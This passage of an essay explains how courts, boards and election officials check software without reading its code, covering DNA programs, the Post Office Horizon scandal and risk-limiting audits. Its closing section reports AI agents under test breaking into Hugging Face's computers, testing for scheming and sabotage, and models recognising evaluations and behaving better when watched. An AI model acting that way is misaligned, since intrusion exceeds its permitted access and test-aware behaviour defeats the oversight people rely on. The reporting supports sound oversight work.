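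The laboratory could have found this fault without reading the code, by rerunning its validation samples after the change and comparing the results with the earlier ones. It would have found about a quarter of the samples affected, and anyone who could read a spreadsheet could have asked why. But an outsider would have needed to know about the change, or to have the program and the samples to test. Defence lawyers had neither, and the laboratory's own description would have misled them. Adams needed the code because every other account of the method was out of date.

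A judge could also reject FST's results without seeing the code. In *People v. Collins* (2015), Mark Dwyer, a trial judge in Brooklyn, excluded them after hearing experts on both sides. New York law requires new scientific evidence to be generally accepted by scientists in the field, and he found that FST was not. He also objected that defence experts could not use the program to test their own theories. The ruling protected the defendants in front of him, but he did not identify the hidden function, so no one learned from the ruling what was wrong with the results in other cases.

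### TrueAllele and the case for testing

The same question arose in New Jersey over TrueAllele, a rival program from the Pennsylvania company Cybergenetics. Prosecutors charged Corey Pickett and another man with firing into a crowd, killing one person and injuring a ten-year-old girl. DNA from two guns and a ski mask was unsuitable for traditional analysis, but TrueAllele linked Pickett to one gun and the mask (Associated Press, 2021). His lawyers asked for the source code. Cybergenetics co-founder Mark Perlin testified that it was a trade secret, and the trial judge denied the request.

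The Superior Court of New Jersey's appeal court reversed that decision in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021). It held that an independent expert could examine the code before the trial judge decided whether to admit the evidence, according to *Victory for Transparency in Probabilistic Genotyping Case* (2021) by Harvard's Cyberlaw Clinic, which had filed a brief supporting access. The judges pointed to errors in other forensic software. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* quotes their statement that fairness demanded access where someone's liberty was at stake.

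Cybergenetics had offered to let experts read TrueAllele's code but not run it, and to take notes with pen and paper, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021). The program has about 170,000 lines of code. At ten lines an hour, a rate that came up in the case, a reviewer working 2,000 hours a year would need eight and a half years to read it. The Markup reports that defence experts later won an electronic copy that they could run and test. This access is much more useful because a reviewer can change an input, see which lines of code it affects and concentrate on those.

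In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered a machine that tests drivers' breath for alcohol, after independent reviewers had examined its code. The reviewers found an error that could affect the result when the police took a third breath sample. The court ordered a correction and accepted the machine. Letting experts examine the code therefore need not make the evidence unusable, and it may even benefit a maker whose product is sound.

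Prosecutors took the opposite view of what makes forensic software reliable. Thirteen days after the *Pickett* ruling, they asked the court to reconsider, arguing that its opinion "relied on incorrect information", according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). The makers of STRmix (2021) also complained that briefs in the case had misdescribed their program. The argument for testing is that a jury needs to know whether the program gives the right answer, and the direct way to find out is to try it on samples with known contributors. An expert who reads 170,000 lines of code may find many untidy passages that don't affect any result. In a later case involving STRmix, the State of New Jersey emphasised how many times the program had been tested against known answers and complained that most of the defence experts had never tried it.

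There is a good way to test likelihood ratios without the code. Write *S* for "the suspect contributed" and *U* for "an unknown person contributed instead". If the calculation is correct, the average ratio among people who did not contribute is

Σ P(result | *U*) × P(result | *S*) / P(result | *U*) = Σ P(result | *S*) = 1,

where the sum runs over every result the test could give, provided that each is possible under *U*. If a fraction *f* of innocent people got a ratio of at least *x*, they would contribute at least *fx* to that average, so *f* can't be more than 1/*x*. A ratio of 1,000 or more should therefore turn up for at most one innocent person in 1,000. If a tester finds ten in 1,000, the program is probably overstating its evidence, whatever its code looks like.

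This test is hard to apply to the enormous ratios that prosecutors often present, because the 3/*n* rule then requires millions of independent comparisons. FST's study included over half a million comparisons, but they weren't independent because they reused the same people and samples. Also, a program that works well on fresh blood from two people may do badly on traces left on a gun by four.

It also matters who tests the software. In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology called such programs promising but wanted people independent of the developers to study them. In a draft review published in 2021, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government laboratory, found too little public data for outsiders to assess how reliable the software was. Validated programs can also disagree about the same evidence. In a 2016 murder case in upstate New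 York, the STRmix result implicated the defendant, Oral Hillary, but the TrueAllele result did not. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the local laboratory had not done its own validation, and he later acquitted Hillary.

The courts have not settled on one answer. In *People v. Wakefield* (2022), New York's highest court upheld a murder conviction that rested partly on the DNA program TrueAllele, though the defence had never seen the source code. The judges relied on validation studies and on other laboratories' use of the program. Two years earlier, in *People v. Williams*, the same court had ruled that a trial judge should have held a hearing before admitting FST, a program developed and controlled by the laboratory that used it. A defendant's access to code can also depend on whether the police arrest him in New York or New Jersey.

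FST shows why supporters of validation can't rely on a study alone. Its developers published a sizeable study, but it covered an earlier version of the program. A court that relies on testing should at least require the maker to identify the version that produced the evidence, list every change since the study and show that someone repeated the tests. If the maker can't do that, or if the crime sample falls outside the range tested, the case for opening the code is much stronger.

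### How a branch's accounts became evidence of theft

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its British branches in 1999. Fujitsu, a Japanese technology company, supplied and maintained it. Subpostmasters, self-employed people who ran most of the branches, entered sales, withdrawals and deliveries of cash at a counter terminal, and Horizon calculated how much money the branch should hold. At the end of each accounting period, the subpostmaster counted the cash. If the total was below Horizon's figure, the Post Office treated the difference as the subpostmaster's debt.

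In 2015, a Horizon fault made the Dalmellington branch in Scotland appear to be £24,000 short. A subpostmaster tried to record the arrival of £8,000 in cash, but the screen did not move on after she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again. Horizon recorded the delivery four times, for a total of £32,000. When Fujitsu investigated, it found 112 similar incidents at 88 branches over five years.

The cash count was an outcome check because it compared Horizon's figure with physical cash. A shortfall could mean theft, a mistake at the counter or a software fault. But the Post Office assumed that Horizon was right, so it treated every discrepancy as evidence against the subpostmaster. Subpostmasters often could not show that Horizon was wrong because they could see only part of the data.

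She also had to accept the accounts before she could start the next period. Some subpostmasters paid the difference from their savings. Others entered a cash figure that matched Horizon's, hoping that the error would correct itself, and so signed false accounts. If auditors then counted the cash, the Post Office could accuse them of both false accounting and theft. It brought its own prosecutions, and many people pleaded guilty to false accounting because the Post Office offered to drop the theft charge. Jo Hamilton, a subpostmaster in Hampshire, was one of them. A shortfall of about £2,000 had once doubled while she followed instructions from the Post Office's helpline.

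Around 1,000 people were wrongly prosecuted, and compensation so far comes to more than £1.7 billion, according to Lloyd's October 2026 news report *Post Office scandal*.

### What reached the board

The Post Office's leaders received many assurances that Horizon was sound, and several warnings. In August 2010 Rod Ismay, a senior finance manager, wrote an internal report listing reasons for confidence in the system. He later told the public inquiry that his managing director had asked him for reassurance, not a balanced assessment. His report advised against an independent review and pointed out that the Post Office would have to disclose the results in court. The Post Office was prosecuting people, so having to disclose the results was a very bad reason to avoid a review.

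In 2012 the Post Office hired Second Sight, a firm of forensic accountants, after pressure from members of Parliament. Its interim report reached the board in July 2013. Second Sight had so far found no system-wide problem, but it described two bugs in Horizon that had affected 76 branches. In public, the Post Office emphasised the finding that there was no system-wide problem so far. A director with no technical training could have asked how long Fujitsu had known about the bugs, and whether anyone had told the people on trial.

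A week later, Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that the Fujitsu engineer Gareth Jenkins had known about bugs and failed to mention them to the courts. Jenkins's evidence had supported prosecutions. Alice Perkins, who chaired the board, told the inquiry that she had not seen Clarke's advice at the time.

The board sought further assurance in 2014, and the accounting firm Deloitte reviewed the documents about Horizon's controls but did not test the system. Michael Power's criticism of auditors who check the paperwork instead of the work applies here. Even so, Deloitte noted that Fujitsu staff could add transactions to a branch's accounts. This mattered to anyone accused of theft, because it meant that someone else could have changed the figures. The Post Office kept denying that this was possible.

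Perkins's successor, Tim Parker, asked Jonathan Swift, a senior barrister, to review how the Post Office had handled the complaints. Swift's 2016 report recommended more work on Fujitsu's access to branch accounts and on whether the Post Office had charged people with theft without enough evidence. Parker did not give the report to the rest of the board, and told the inquiry that he had followed legal advice.

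Ministers had the same problem. The government later admitted that the Post Office had misled it with constant reassurances, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office dishonesty in Horizon scandal is reason enough*. Alan Bates, the former subpostmaster who led the campaign, told the inquiry that civil servants and the Post Office had been briefing ministers "in the direction they wanted", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office scandal*.

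The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, published the first volume of his final report in July 2025. He found that some senior people at the Post Office had known that the original Horizon, used until 2010, could make errors, and that some employees knew of bugs in its replacement. He also considered it a real possibility that Horizon had contributed to 13 suicides. The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers* reports these findings and adds that he left blame to a later report. According to City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs 'maintained fiction' on faulty Horizon system*, Fujitsu employees also knew about the bugs, yet managers at both Fujitsu and the Post Office "maintained a fiction" that the accounts were accurate.

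None of these directors needed to read Horizon's code. A director could have asked for Fujitsu's list of known errors and the names of the branches each error had affected, then had someone compare that list with the Post Office's prosecutions. Instead, the board accepted assurances from people who would be in serious trouble if the system turned out to be faulty.

### How the High Court reached the opposite conclusion

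Bates and 554 other claimants took the Post Office to court. The judge, Peter Fraser, dealt first with their contracts and then with the software. In his High Court judgment on the software, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), Fraser records that he allowed each side an IT expert, Mr Coyne for the claimants and Dr Worden for the Post Office. After he ruled against the Post Office on the contracts in March 2019, it interrupted the software trial by asking him to step aside for apparent bias. He refused, and the Court of Appeal would not hear the Post Office's challenge.

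The most important documents came from Fujitsu, whose engineers had kept a *known error log*, with thousands of entries describing faults and how to deal with them, and a separate set of more than 200,000 incident records. The Post Office had resisted disclosing the log, and its barrister had called it a red herring. Once the two experts could read it, they could trace a fault from a subpostmaster's complaint to an engineer's diagnosis and see how long the repair took. They eventually agreed there was strong evidence that between 12 and 29 distinct bugs had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

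This agreement made the judge's task much easier. He could start with what the Post Office's own expert had conceded, so he did not have to choose between two experts on every technical point, as the novice in Goldman's problem must. He could also check the experts' opinions against records that Fujitsu's engineers had written for their own use before anyone sued.

Cross-examination helped clarify whether Fujitsu's engineers could change a branch's data remotely without the subpostmaster knowing, which the records had left in dispute. Richard Roll, who had worked for Fujitsu in the early 2000s, gave evidence that they could. A Fujitsu witness first disputed this, then corrected his written statement. *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation*, by the claimants' barristers (Green, Donnelly and colleagues, 2020), concludes that a party needs a realistic case with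 careful evidence from both experts and factual witnesses. The barristers had won, which gave them a reason to favour this conclusion, but the episode supports it.

Worden tried to show statistically that bugs could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected the analysis because he did not accept its assumptions. Even a low error rate could produce many false shortfalls. About 13,000 branches balancing their accounts monthly for 20 years would produce roughly three million sets of accounts. If bugs caused a false shortfall in only one set in 10,000, there would be about 300. The Post Office chose people to prosecute from the much smaller set of cases with unexplained shortfalls, where software faults would be far more common than in the full three million.

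Fraser concluded that the original Horizon was not remotely robust and that the version introduced in 2010 also had significant bugs, though later versions were much better. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024.

The experts worked mainly from error records, design documents and data, and Fraser's findings do not depend on a line-by-line review of the source code. But the court still relied on technical inspection, because it was reading the notes of Fujitsu engineers who had already examined the software to diagnose its faults. If the engineers had not kept notes, or had never found the faults, the claimants would have needed another way to examine the system.

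In 2010, a jury heard two experts and still convicted Seema Misra, who blamed Horizon for a shortfall of about £74,000 at her branch in Surrey. Her expert, Charles McLachlan, could only suggest ways in which the software might have failed, whereas Coyne could point to faults that Fujitsu had recorded. Jenkins gave evidence for the prosecution. Days before the trial, a Post Office lawyer had received a report of a newly discovered bug that made branch accounts wrong, but the defence did not get it. Misra was pregnant when the judge sent her to prison for 15 months.

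| Case | What the court had to decide | What it needed to see | Why less was not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Johnson*, 2016 | Whether the DNA calculation was sound enough for a jury | Source code | The laboratory's published method left out a later change |
| *Pickett*, 2021 | Whether to admit a new program's results | Source code and related documents, in the appeal court's view | The judges would not rely on validation studies alone when similar programs had contained errors |
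| *Misra*, 2010 | Whether Horizon could have caused the shortfall | Fujitsu's records of known bugs, which it did not get | Her expert could not show that any suspected fault was real |
| *Bates*, 2019 | Whether Horizon had made false shortfalls over 20 years | Error logs, incident records and engineers' testimony | The Post Office's assurances were false, and one version of the code would not show what had happened at each branch |

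Source code and error logs are useful for finding different faults. FST's hidden function worked as its programmers intended, so an error log would not have recorded it. Horizon's bugs were often intermittent and depended on a frozen screen or a lost connection, so a programmer could read the relevant lines and miss the bugs. Because Horizon had changed many times since 1999, the code in use in 2019 would also have been poor evidence about a branch's accounts in 2003.

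Both methods also cost far more than most defendants can afford, and a right to inspect software helps only if someone can pay for the inspection. The Post Office agreed to pay the claimants £58 million, but most of it went on legal fees. A subpostmaster facing a £5,000 shortfall could not have paid for experts to read thousands of log entries. The Champion (2018), a magazine for American defence lawyers, reports that software vendors often prohibit independent review and that courts have often refused defence experts access even under protective orders.

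### The presumption that computers work

A change in English law made it harder for subpostmasters to challenge Horizon's records. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer records to show that the computer had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the records. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette, and Parliament repealed it. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. If a defendant produces such evidence, the prosecution has to prove that the computer was reliable.

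The presumption that a machine was working properly makes sense for a shop's till or an office clock, because a court can't investigate every such device that comes up in evidence. In the Horizon cases, it left subpostmasters to find the fault, though they had the least access to the records. The Post Office had those records or could get them from Fujitsu, and it could defeat a challenge by not disclosing them.

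The UK government asked for views on reform in January 2025. Its *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) suggests that reform cover evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of an AI system, but not material that a device only records, such as photographs and text messages. The paper would also exclude breathalyser readouts, although New Jersey's reviewers found a coding error in a breathalyser.

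Reform has been slow. On 11 February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed bringing section 69 back and asked what had come of the government's consultation a year earlier. She withdrew her amendment but asked the minister to return with a solution, according to Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Later that month, when the presumption still applied, another minister, Lord Stockwood, said work was under way to bring the issue to a "logical conclusion", as reported in GRIP's *UK minister hints at change in controversial legal presumption on computer evidence*.

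Restoring the old section might achieve less than its supporters hope. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords, then the highest court, allowed a store detective to vouch for a shop's computerised tills because she knew how they normally worked. A Post Office manager might have vouched for Horizon in the same way. The UK Government also said in a press release that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court about its evidence, but accepted that a change could make it easier for defendants to question computer evidence.

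A group of lawyers and computer scientists proposed a more practical rule in *Recommendations for the Probity of Computer Evidence* (Marshall, Christie and colleagues, 2021). Anyone relying on a computer's records would first have to disclose its known faults, the changes made to it and any reviews of its reliability. If the disclosures raised doubts, they would have to prove that the faults had not affected the evidence. Misra's lawyers would have been entitled to the bug report that never reached them. The rule might also have exposed the change to FST, if the laboratory had listed it honestly. A prosecutor could still leave something out, so a judge needs the power to send an expert to look for it.

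## Election audits: checking the result without trusting the code

English courts start by presuming that a computer worked, but election security specialists expect voting software to contain faults that no inspector will find. They therefore look for ways to run elections so that if a hidden fault changes the winner, people can detect it. Their method is the strongest case for oversight without a code audit, because county workers who have never seen the code can use it to overturn a computer's result.

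### A record the software can't change

In 2006 many American voters used touch-screen machines that kept votes only in electronic memory. If a losing candidate challenged the result, officials had no separate record to compare it with. These machines were not *software-independent*. *On the notion of "software independence" in voting systems* (Rivest and Wack, 2006) uses that term for a voting system in which an undetected change or error in the software cannot cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

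Paper ballots counted by a scanner meet this definition. A faulty scanner can still report the wrong winner, but a hand count of the stored ballots would reveal the mistake. The system is *strongly* software-independent if officials can also correct the result without holding the election again, and *weakly* software-independent if they can only detect the error.

Two years later, Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of 'software independence' in voting systems*, suggested applying the definition by imagining an adversary who can secretly replace any of the software. If she could then rig the election without fear of detection, the system depends on its software.

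Rivest and Wack doubted that inspecting the code could provide the same assurance. Two swapped characters in a large program can cause a serious error. Certification shows at most that a machine is running the approved software, which may be faulty. One voting system held only 3,000 votes when officials expected it to hold 10,000. It lost 4,400 votes, and officials had to rerun part of the election. Rivest and Wack thought that testing machines during the election would probably have missed the fault. They also rejected using a second computer to check the first, because officials would then have to trust the software on both. Rivest's later paper sums up the approach as "Verify the election results, not the voting system".

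### How a ballot-polling audit works

Paper protects an election only if somebody looks at it, and counting every ballot by hand is slow. A *risk-limiting audit* uses a random sample, which people enlarge until they have strong evidence for the reported winner. Lindeman and Stark (2012) describe a simple version called a *ballot-polling* audit:

1. Each voter marks a paper ballot, or checks one that a machine has printed, before a scanner counts it.
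2. Officials store the ballots securely and write a *manifest*, which lists every batch and how many ballots it contains. They check that the total matches the reported results.
3. After the machines have reported a winner, people roll dice in public to produce a long random number, called the *seed*.
4. A published program turns the seed into a list of ballots to inspect. If the first two batches hold 230 and 312 ballots, for example, the number 254 means the 24th ballot in the second batch. Anyone can run the program with the same seed and confirm the list.
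5. People find each ballot, read it by eye and update a running statistic, *T*, which measures the evidence that the reported winner really won.
6. If *T* reaches a level that officials fixed in advance, the audit stops and the result stands. Otherwise the audit continues, if necessary until people have counted every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the machines' result.

Because the dice come after the machines have reported, the software can't behave well only on the ballots that people will inspect.

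The *risk limit* is the largest chance that the audit will stop before a full hand count if the reported winner lost. It holds whatever made the result wrong, from a bug to deliberate fraud, provided that the paper ballots record the votes correctly. It differs from the chance that the final result is wrong, though people sometimes confuse the two. Suppose the machines report the wrong winner in one election in 1,000 and the risk limit is 5%. The audits would miss at most 5% of those errors, so at most one election in 20,000 would end with the wrong winner.

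### Why a few hundred ballots can be enough

*BRAVO*, by Lindeman, Stark and Yates, sets out the best-known rule for this kind of audit. In a two-candidate election, where *p* is the reported winner's share of the vote and *α* is the risk limit, the auditors start with a number *T* equal to 1. They multiply *T* by 2*p* for each ballot that favours the reported winner and by 2(1 − *p*) for each one that favours the loser, and they stop when *T* reaches 1/*α*.

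With a risk limit of 5%, the audit stops at 1/0.05, or 20. If the reported result is 55% to 45%, each ballot for the winner multiplies *T* by 1.1 and each ballot for the loser multiplies it by 0.9. Suppose the first 600 ballots split 330 to 270, matching the reported shares. Then

*T* = 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ ≈ 20.2,

which is just enough to stop. If they had split 300 to 300, *T* would be about 0.05 and the audit would continue.

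The rule works because *T* behaves like a fair bet if the election was really a tie. Each ballot is then equally likely to favour either candidate, so the average multiplier is

½ × 2*p* + ½ × 2(1 − *p*) = 1.

A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. If the chance were higher, she could stop at £20 and end up with more than £1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. In the same way, *T* has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 in a tied election. If the reported winner actually lost, the average multiplier is below 1 and the chance is even smaller. The auditors can therefore check *T* after every ballot without raising the risk. Like the figures in the DNA cases, *T* is a likelihood ratio: the probability of the sample under the reported result divided by its probability under a tie.

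The amount of work depends on the margin *m*, the gap between the candidates' shares. If the reported shares are right, the natural logarithm of *T* grows by about *m*²/2 per ballot on average. It has to reach ln(1/*α*), so the expected number of ballots is roughly

2 ln(1/*α*) / *m*²,

a formula that also appears in Rivest (2017), *ClipAudit*. At a 5% risk limit it gives these averages:

| Winner's lead | Ballots to inspect, on average |
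|---|---|
| 20 points | 150 |
| 10 points | 600 |
| 2 points | 15,000 |
| 1 point | 60,000 |

The formula for the sample size does not include the number of ballots cast because, for a given vote share, a randomly drawn ballot has the same chance of favouring the winner whether the electorate is 100,000 or 10 million. Lindeman and Stark calculated that about 97 ballots out of 13.7 million would have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California at a 10% risk limit. In a close race in a small town, however, it may be simpler to count every ballot.

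These figures are averages, and according to *rlacalc*, an online calculator for planning audits, the actual number can vary by a factor of ten or more. The rule can also force an unnecessary full hand count. In an example from Rivest's 2017 paper, the machines report 70% for a candidate who actually won with 60%. The true share is closer to a tie than to the reported result, so the audit will probably go to a full count. Lindeman and Stark reduce this risk by using a share slightly lower than the reported one.

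Auditors need far fewer ballots if the machine keeps its reading of each one, because they can compare that reading with the paper. This is called a *comparison* audit. At a 10% risk limit, Lindeman and Stark's rule requires about 4.8/*m* ballots if the auditors find no errors, where *m* is the lead as a fraction of the ballots cast. For a 2-point lead, that is 240 ballots, compared with about 11,500 for ballot polling. In Merced County, California, auditors confirmed the 2011 mayoral result by checking 198 of 7,120 ballots, although the lead was under 3%.

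### Audits in Georgia and other states

Georgia held its first statewide audit after the 2020 presidential election. Joe Biden led by about a quarter of a percentage point, so a ballot-polling audit would have needed a sample of about a million ballots. Officials counted every ballot by hand instead. The hand and machine counts differed by no more than 0.73% in any county, according to Good Morning America.

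Georgia now audits more contests. In November 2026, state employees rolled 20 ten-sided dice to begin a record 20 audits, as WSB-TV reported in *Georgia election 2026* (2026). Workers counted whole batches by hand and compared the totals with the machines'. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that the audits covered 600 batches and 1,050,204 ballots, with a 5% risk limit. They confirmed every winner. The audits needed so many ballots partly because the batches averaged about 1,750 ballots each. Lindeman and Stark point out that 100 randomly chosen ballots can be almost as informative as 100 entire precincts.

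Georgia also requires officials to finish the audit before they certify the result, and the audit can't end until it has met the risk limit, according to Verified Voting, an organisation that tracks election law.

Pennsylvania audited its 2026 race for governor in a similar way and streamed the dice rolls live, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Department of State Begins Risk-Limiting Audit of 2026 General Election* (2026). Texas began its first mandatory audit the same month, and its officials said 16 states already used the method, as Radcliffe reported in *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep* (2026).

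Georgia also commissions a check in which a company's software examines images of all the ballots. It found 204 discrepancies in 4.2 million ballots from the November election, according to CBS News' *Secretary of State finds few discrepancies in Georgia midterm election ballot audit* (2026). This check covers every contest, but it uses one program to check another and relies on electronic images, so if a scanner altered an image, only the paper ballot would show it.

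### Three objections to election audits

An audit of this kind shows whether the reported winner matches the paper ballots. If someone has added, removed or altered ballots, even a perfect hand count can confirm the wrong winner. Lindeman and Stark therefore want officials to first establish that the ballots are complete and unaltered, and they warn that an audit without this evidence may be "mere theater". Much of this work requires care more than technical skill. In November 2026, Fulton County in Georgia identified 1,069 ballots for possible rescanning after two scanners malfunctioned, and staff had to check that the number of physical ballots matched the machines' totals, according to CBS News' *Fulton County election officials begin post-election review* (2026). Rivest argues that if an electronic register of who voted has no paper copy, officials have to trust its software about how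 many ballots there should be.

A paper ballot may also be wrong from the start. Georgia's touch-screen machines print a ballot with the voter's choices in words and a QR code, a square barcode that the scanner reads. A hand count of the words would catch a code that didn't match them. But if the machine printed and encoded the wrong name, only the voter could notice. Rivest's definition assumes that enough voters check. In a mock election run by University of Michigan researchers, the machines changed one choice on every printed ballot, and only 6.6% of unprompted voters told a poll worker that something was wrong. At that rate, if machines switched 1,000 of 100,000 votes from one candidate to the other, the margin would move by two points and 66 voters would complain. Poll workers might well assume that those voters had pressed the wrong name.

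Voters who mark ballots by hand avoid this problem but leave stray or faint marks. Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, argued that hand-marked ballots were riskier because they accounted for all the errors found in a check of ballot images (Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026)). That check can't establish which kind of ballot is riskier, because an image of a printed ballot doesn't show what the voter chose on the screen.

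The third objection is that most voters have to take the statistics on trust. Observers can redo the multiplication with a pocket calculator, but they still have to accept that 20 is the right place to stop. The argument about a fair bet is short, though, and a suspicious party can have its own statistician check it in an afternoon. Checking a voting machine's software would take much longer and require the manufacturer's cooperation.

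Wyoming's politicians chose a rule that is easier to explain. By law, every county had to hand count 5% of the ballots in certain races in 2026 and compare the results with the machines' count. Some counties spent less than $500, according to Wyoming Public Radio's *23 counties confirm machine tabulator accuracy after hand count audit* (2026). A fixed percentage can mean counting far more ballots than necessary to confirm a landslide, but too few to confirm a close local race.

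Good statistics may not persuade people who distrust the officials. Writing for a campaign group, Griffiths (2026) complains in *Auditing the Audits* that in most places the people who run an election also certify its integrity. Public dice rolls and outside observers partly address this complaint. Georgia's audits also confirmed heavy losses for Raffensperger's own party, which makes it harder to accuse him of rigging the results in its favor.

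### Applying the method to benefit decisions

An election audit checks a single outcome, so a few errors don't matter if they can't change the winner. A benefits agency makes thousands of separate decisions, and every wrong one can hurt somebody. The agency therefore has to test a different claim, for instance that fewer than 5% of the debts it says people owe are wrong.

The same kind of running statistic can test it. Suppose the agency believes that only 1% of its debts are wrong. A reviewer draws debts at random and decides each one again from payslips and employers' records. For every correct debt she multiplies *T* by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and for every wrong one by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2. If the true error rate is 5%, the average multiplier is

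0.95 × 0.99/0.95 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 1,

so *T* is again a fair bet. A scheme in which 5% or more of the debts are wrong has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20.

If the reviewer finds no errors, 73 cases are enough. Each error adds about 39 more. If 1% of debts are wrong, she will need about 120 cases on average. A minister could require the agency to pass this test before it sends any bills, and to decide every case by hand if it hasn't passed after, say, 500 cases. If half of the first ten debts were wrong, *T* would have fallen to about 0.0004. Robodebt would almost certainly have failed such a test, given the department's own comparison in 2014.

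This procedure doesn't involve reading code, but someone has to make sure the reviewer's evidence is independent. If she had used the same averaged income as Robodebt's software, she would have repeated its mistake and approved nearly every debt. She also has to apply the law rather than the agency's business rules, which may be wrong. And she should reach her decision before seeing the system's, to guard against automation bias.

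Reviewers make mistakes too. In Wyoming's Campbell County, the hand count differed from the machine count in ten places, and all ten were errors by the people counting. An agency should therefore have a second person examine each disagreement before attributing it to the software.

An election audit checks a result that is already final, whereas a benefits system keeps making decisions. A good audit result in March is little evidence of how the system performs in April if the supplier updated the model in between. Even without an update, new applicants can produce different results, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check. The agency would need to audit a fresh sample every month or quarter and after each update. It should choose the cases only after the system has decided them, so that neither the supplier nor the software can treat the audited cases differently.

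### Where sampling can't replace other checks

Some decisions can't be checked in time. If a model predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend within three years of release, nobody can fully check its first predictions until three years have passed. By then the prison service may be using another model. Faster checks, such as asking two parole officers whether they agree with the prediction, measure opinion, and the officers can make the same mistakes as the model.

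Other decisions, such as refusing a loan, prevent anyone from finding out whether they were right. A bank could lend to a small random sample of the people it would have refused and see how many repay. If it made 200 loans of £500 and 30% of the borrowers repaid nothing, it would lose £30,000, which a large bank might consider a reasonable price for the information. A parole board can't test its software this way, because it would have to release dangerous prisoners at random.

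Even where a reviewer could establish the right answer, the organisation may have kept no record of the case. If an employer's software deletes rejected CVs, an auditor has only the successful ones. She can check whether those candidates were qualified but can't find qualified ones the software rejected. The employer needs a complete list of everyone who applied, with the documents each person submitted, as its equivalent of a ballot manifest. This record takes little effort to keep from the start, but nobody can reconstruct it later.

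People may also disagree about the right answer. Lindeman and Stark assume that every ballot has a correct reading, and they require officials to settle the rules for reading ballots before the audit starts. A payslip shows fairly definitely what someone earns. But whether an applicant would make a good manager, or whether an Amsterdam welfare application was "investigation-worthy", depends much more on who is judging, so a disagreement with the software doesn't prove it wrong.

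Sampling works worst against errors that are rare and disastrous. If a system that controls a chemical plant makes a lethal error once in every million decisions, a random sample will probably miss it, and an auditor who does catch it will do so only after it has happened. Rivest and Wack's distinction between strong and weak independence applies here. A benefits agency that keeps its records can refund a wrong debt, though it can't undo the distress, while the plant's operator can only establish afterwards what went wrong.

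A correct result also does not show that a system is safe in other ways. Rivest and Wack limited their definition to accuracy and noted that privacy would need a separate test. A benefits system could calculate every debt correctly and still leak claimants' bank details.

Both papers on software independence call for much more inspection when results can't be checked independently. If officials certified a software-dependent voting system at all, Rivest and Wack wanted its manufacturer to formally prove that the software was correct. Rivest later added that the manufacturer should publish the source code and that officials should be able to prove which version was running. A minister has the same reason to ask for a technical inspection if she is buying software whose mistakes she would discover too late or never. Such an inspection is difficult for large AI models, because nobody can yet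 formally prove that one will always behave correctly.

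## AI companies in 2026: boards, safety reports and outside assessors

Nobody can yet prove that the most capable AI models are safe, so the boards and governments overseeing their developers have to rely on weaker evidence, most of which comes from the developers. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, publish long safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Over the next few months, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let independent assessors work inside their offices, and California sued OpenAI.

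### What the companies publish about themselves

A *system card* is a document that a developer writes and publishes with a new model. It describes what the developer's staff tested, what they found and which safeguards they added, and it sometimes includes results from outsiders. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, says on its *Scheming research* page that it tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI's card to see whether the model would scheme against its users or sabotage their work.

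Some statements in these cards are too general to act on. In the card for an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI writes that it uses "advanced data filtering processes to reduce personal information" in its training data. A director would still have to ask how much personal information is left.

A system card can also change after people have relied on it. OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, expanding its warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in every setting. The company told readers to consider, among other things, the evidence that the model can recognise when it is being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may behave better during it than in ordinary use, so the 3/*n* rule can make the model look safer than it is.

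A *risk report* covers the dangers a company's models pose over a period, rather than a single new product. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* explains that the company chose the name because it was estimating the existing level of risk, not arguing that it had reached a level fixed in advance. Anthropic revised the report several times with an internal team that challenges such claims and with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI models. A leader who reads that a risk is "low" still has to decide whether that level is acceptable.

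In its 186-page report of August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for *misalignment* in high-stakes settings, the danger that a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low", according to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. The discovery led it to revise an earlier rating for chemical and biological risks. A board member could not have learned of the gap from the earlier report, because the people who wrote it didn't know about the gap.

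In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI blogger thezvi welcomed the August report because Anthropic had disclosed alarming things it could have kept quiet. His approval depended on assuming that the company was not leaving out the worst, which he could not check.

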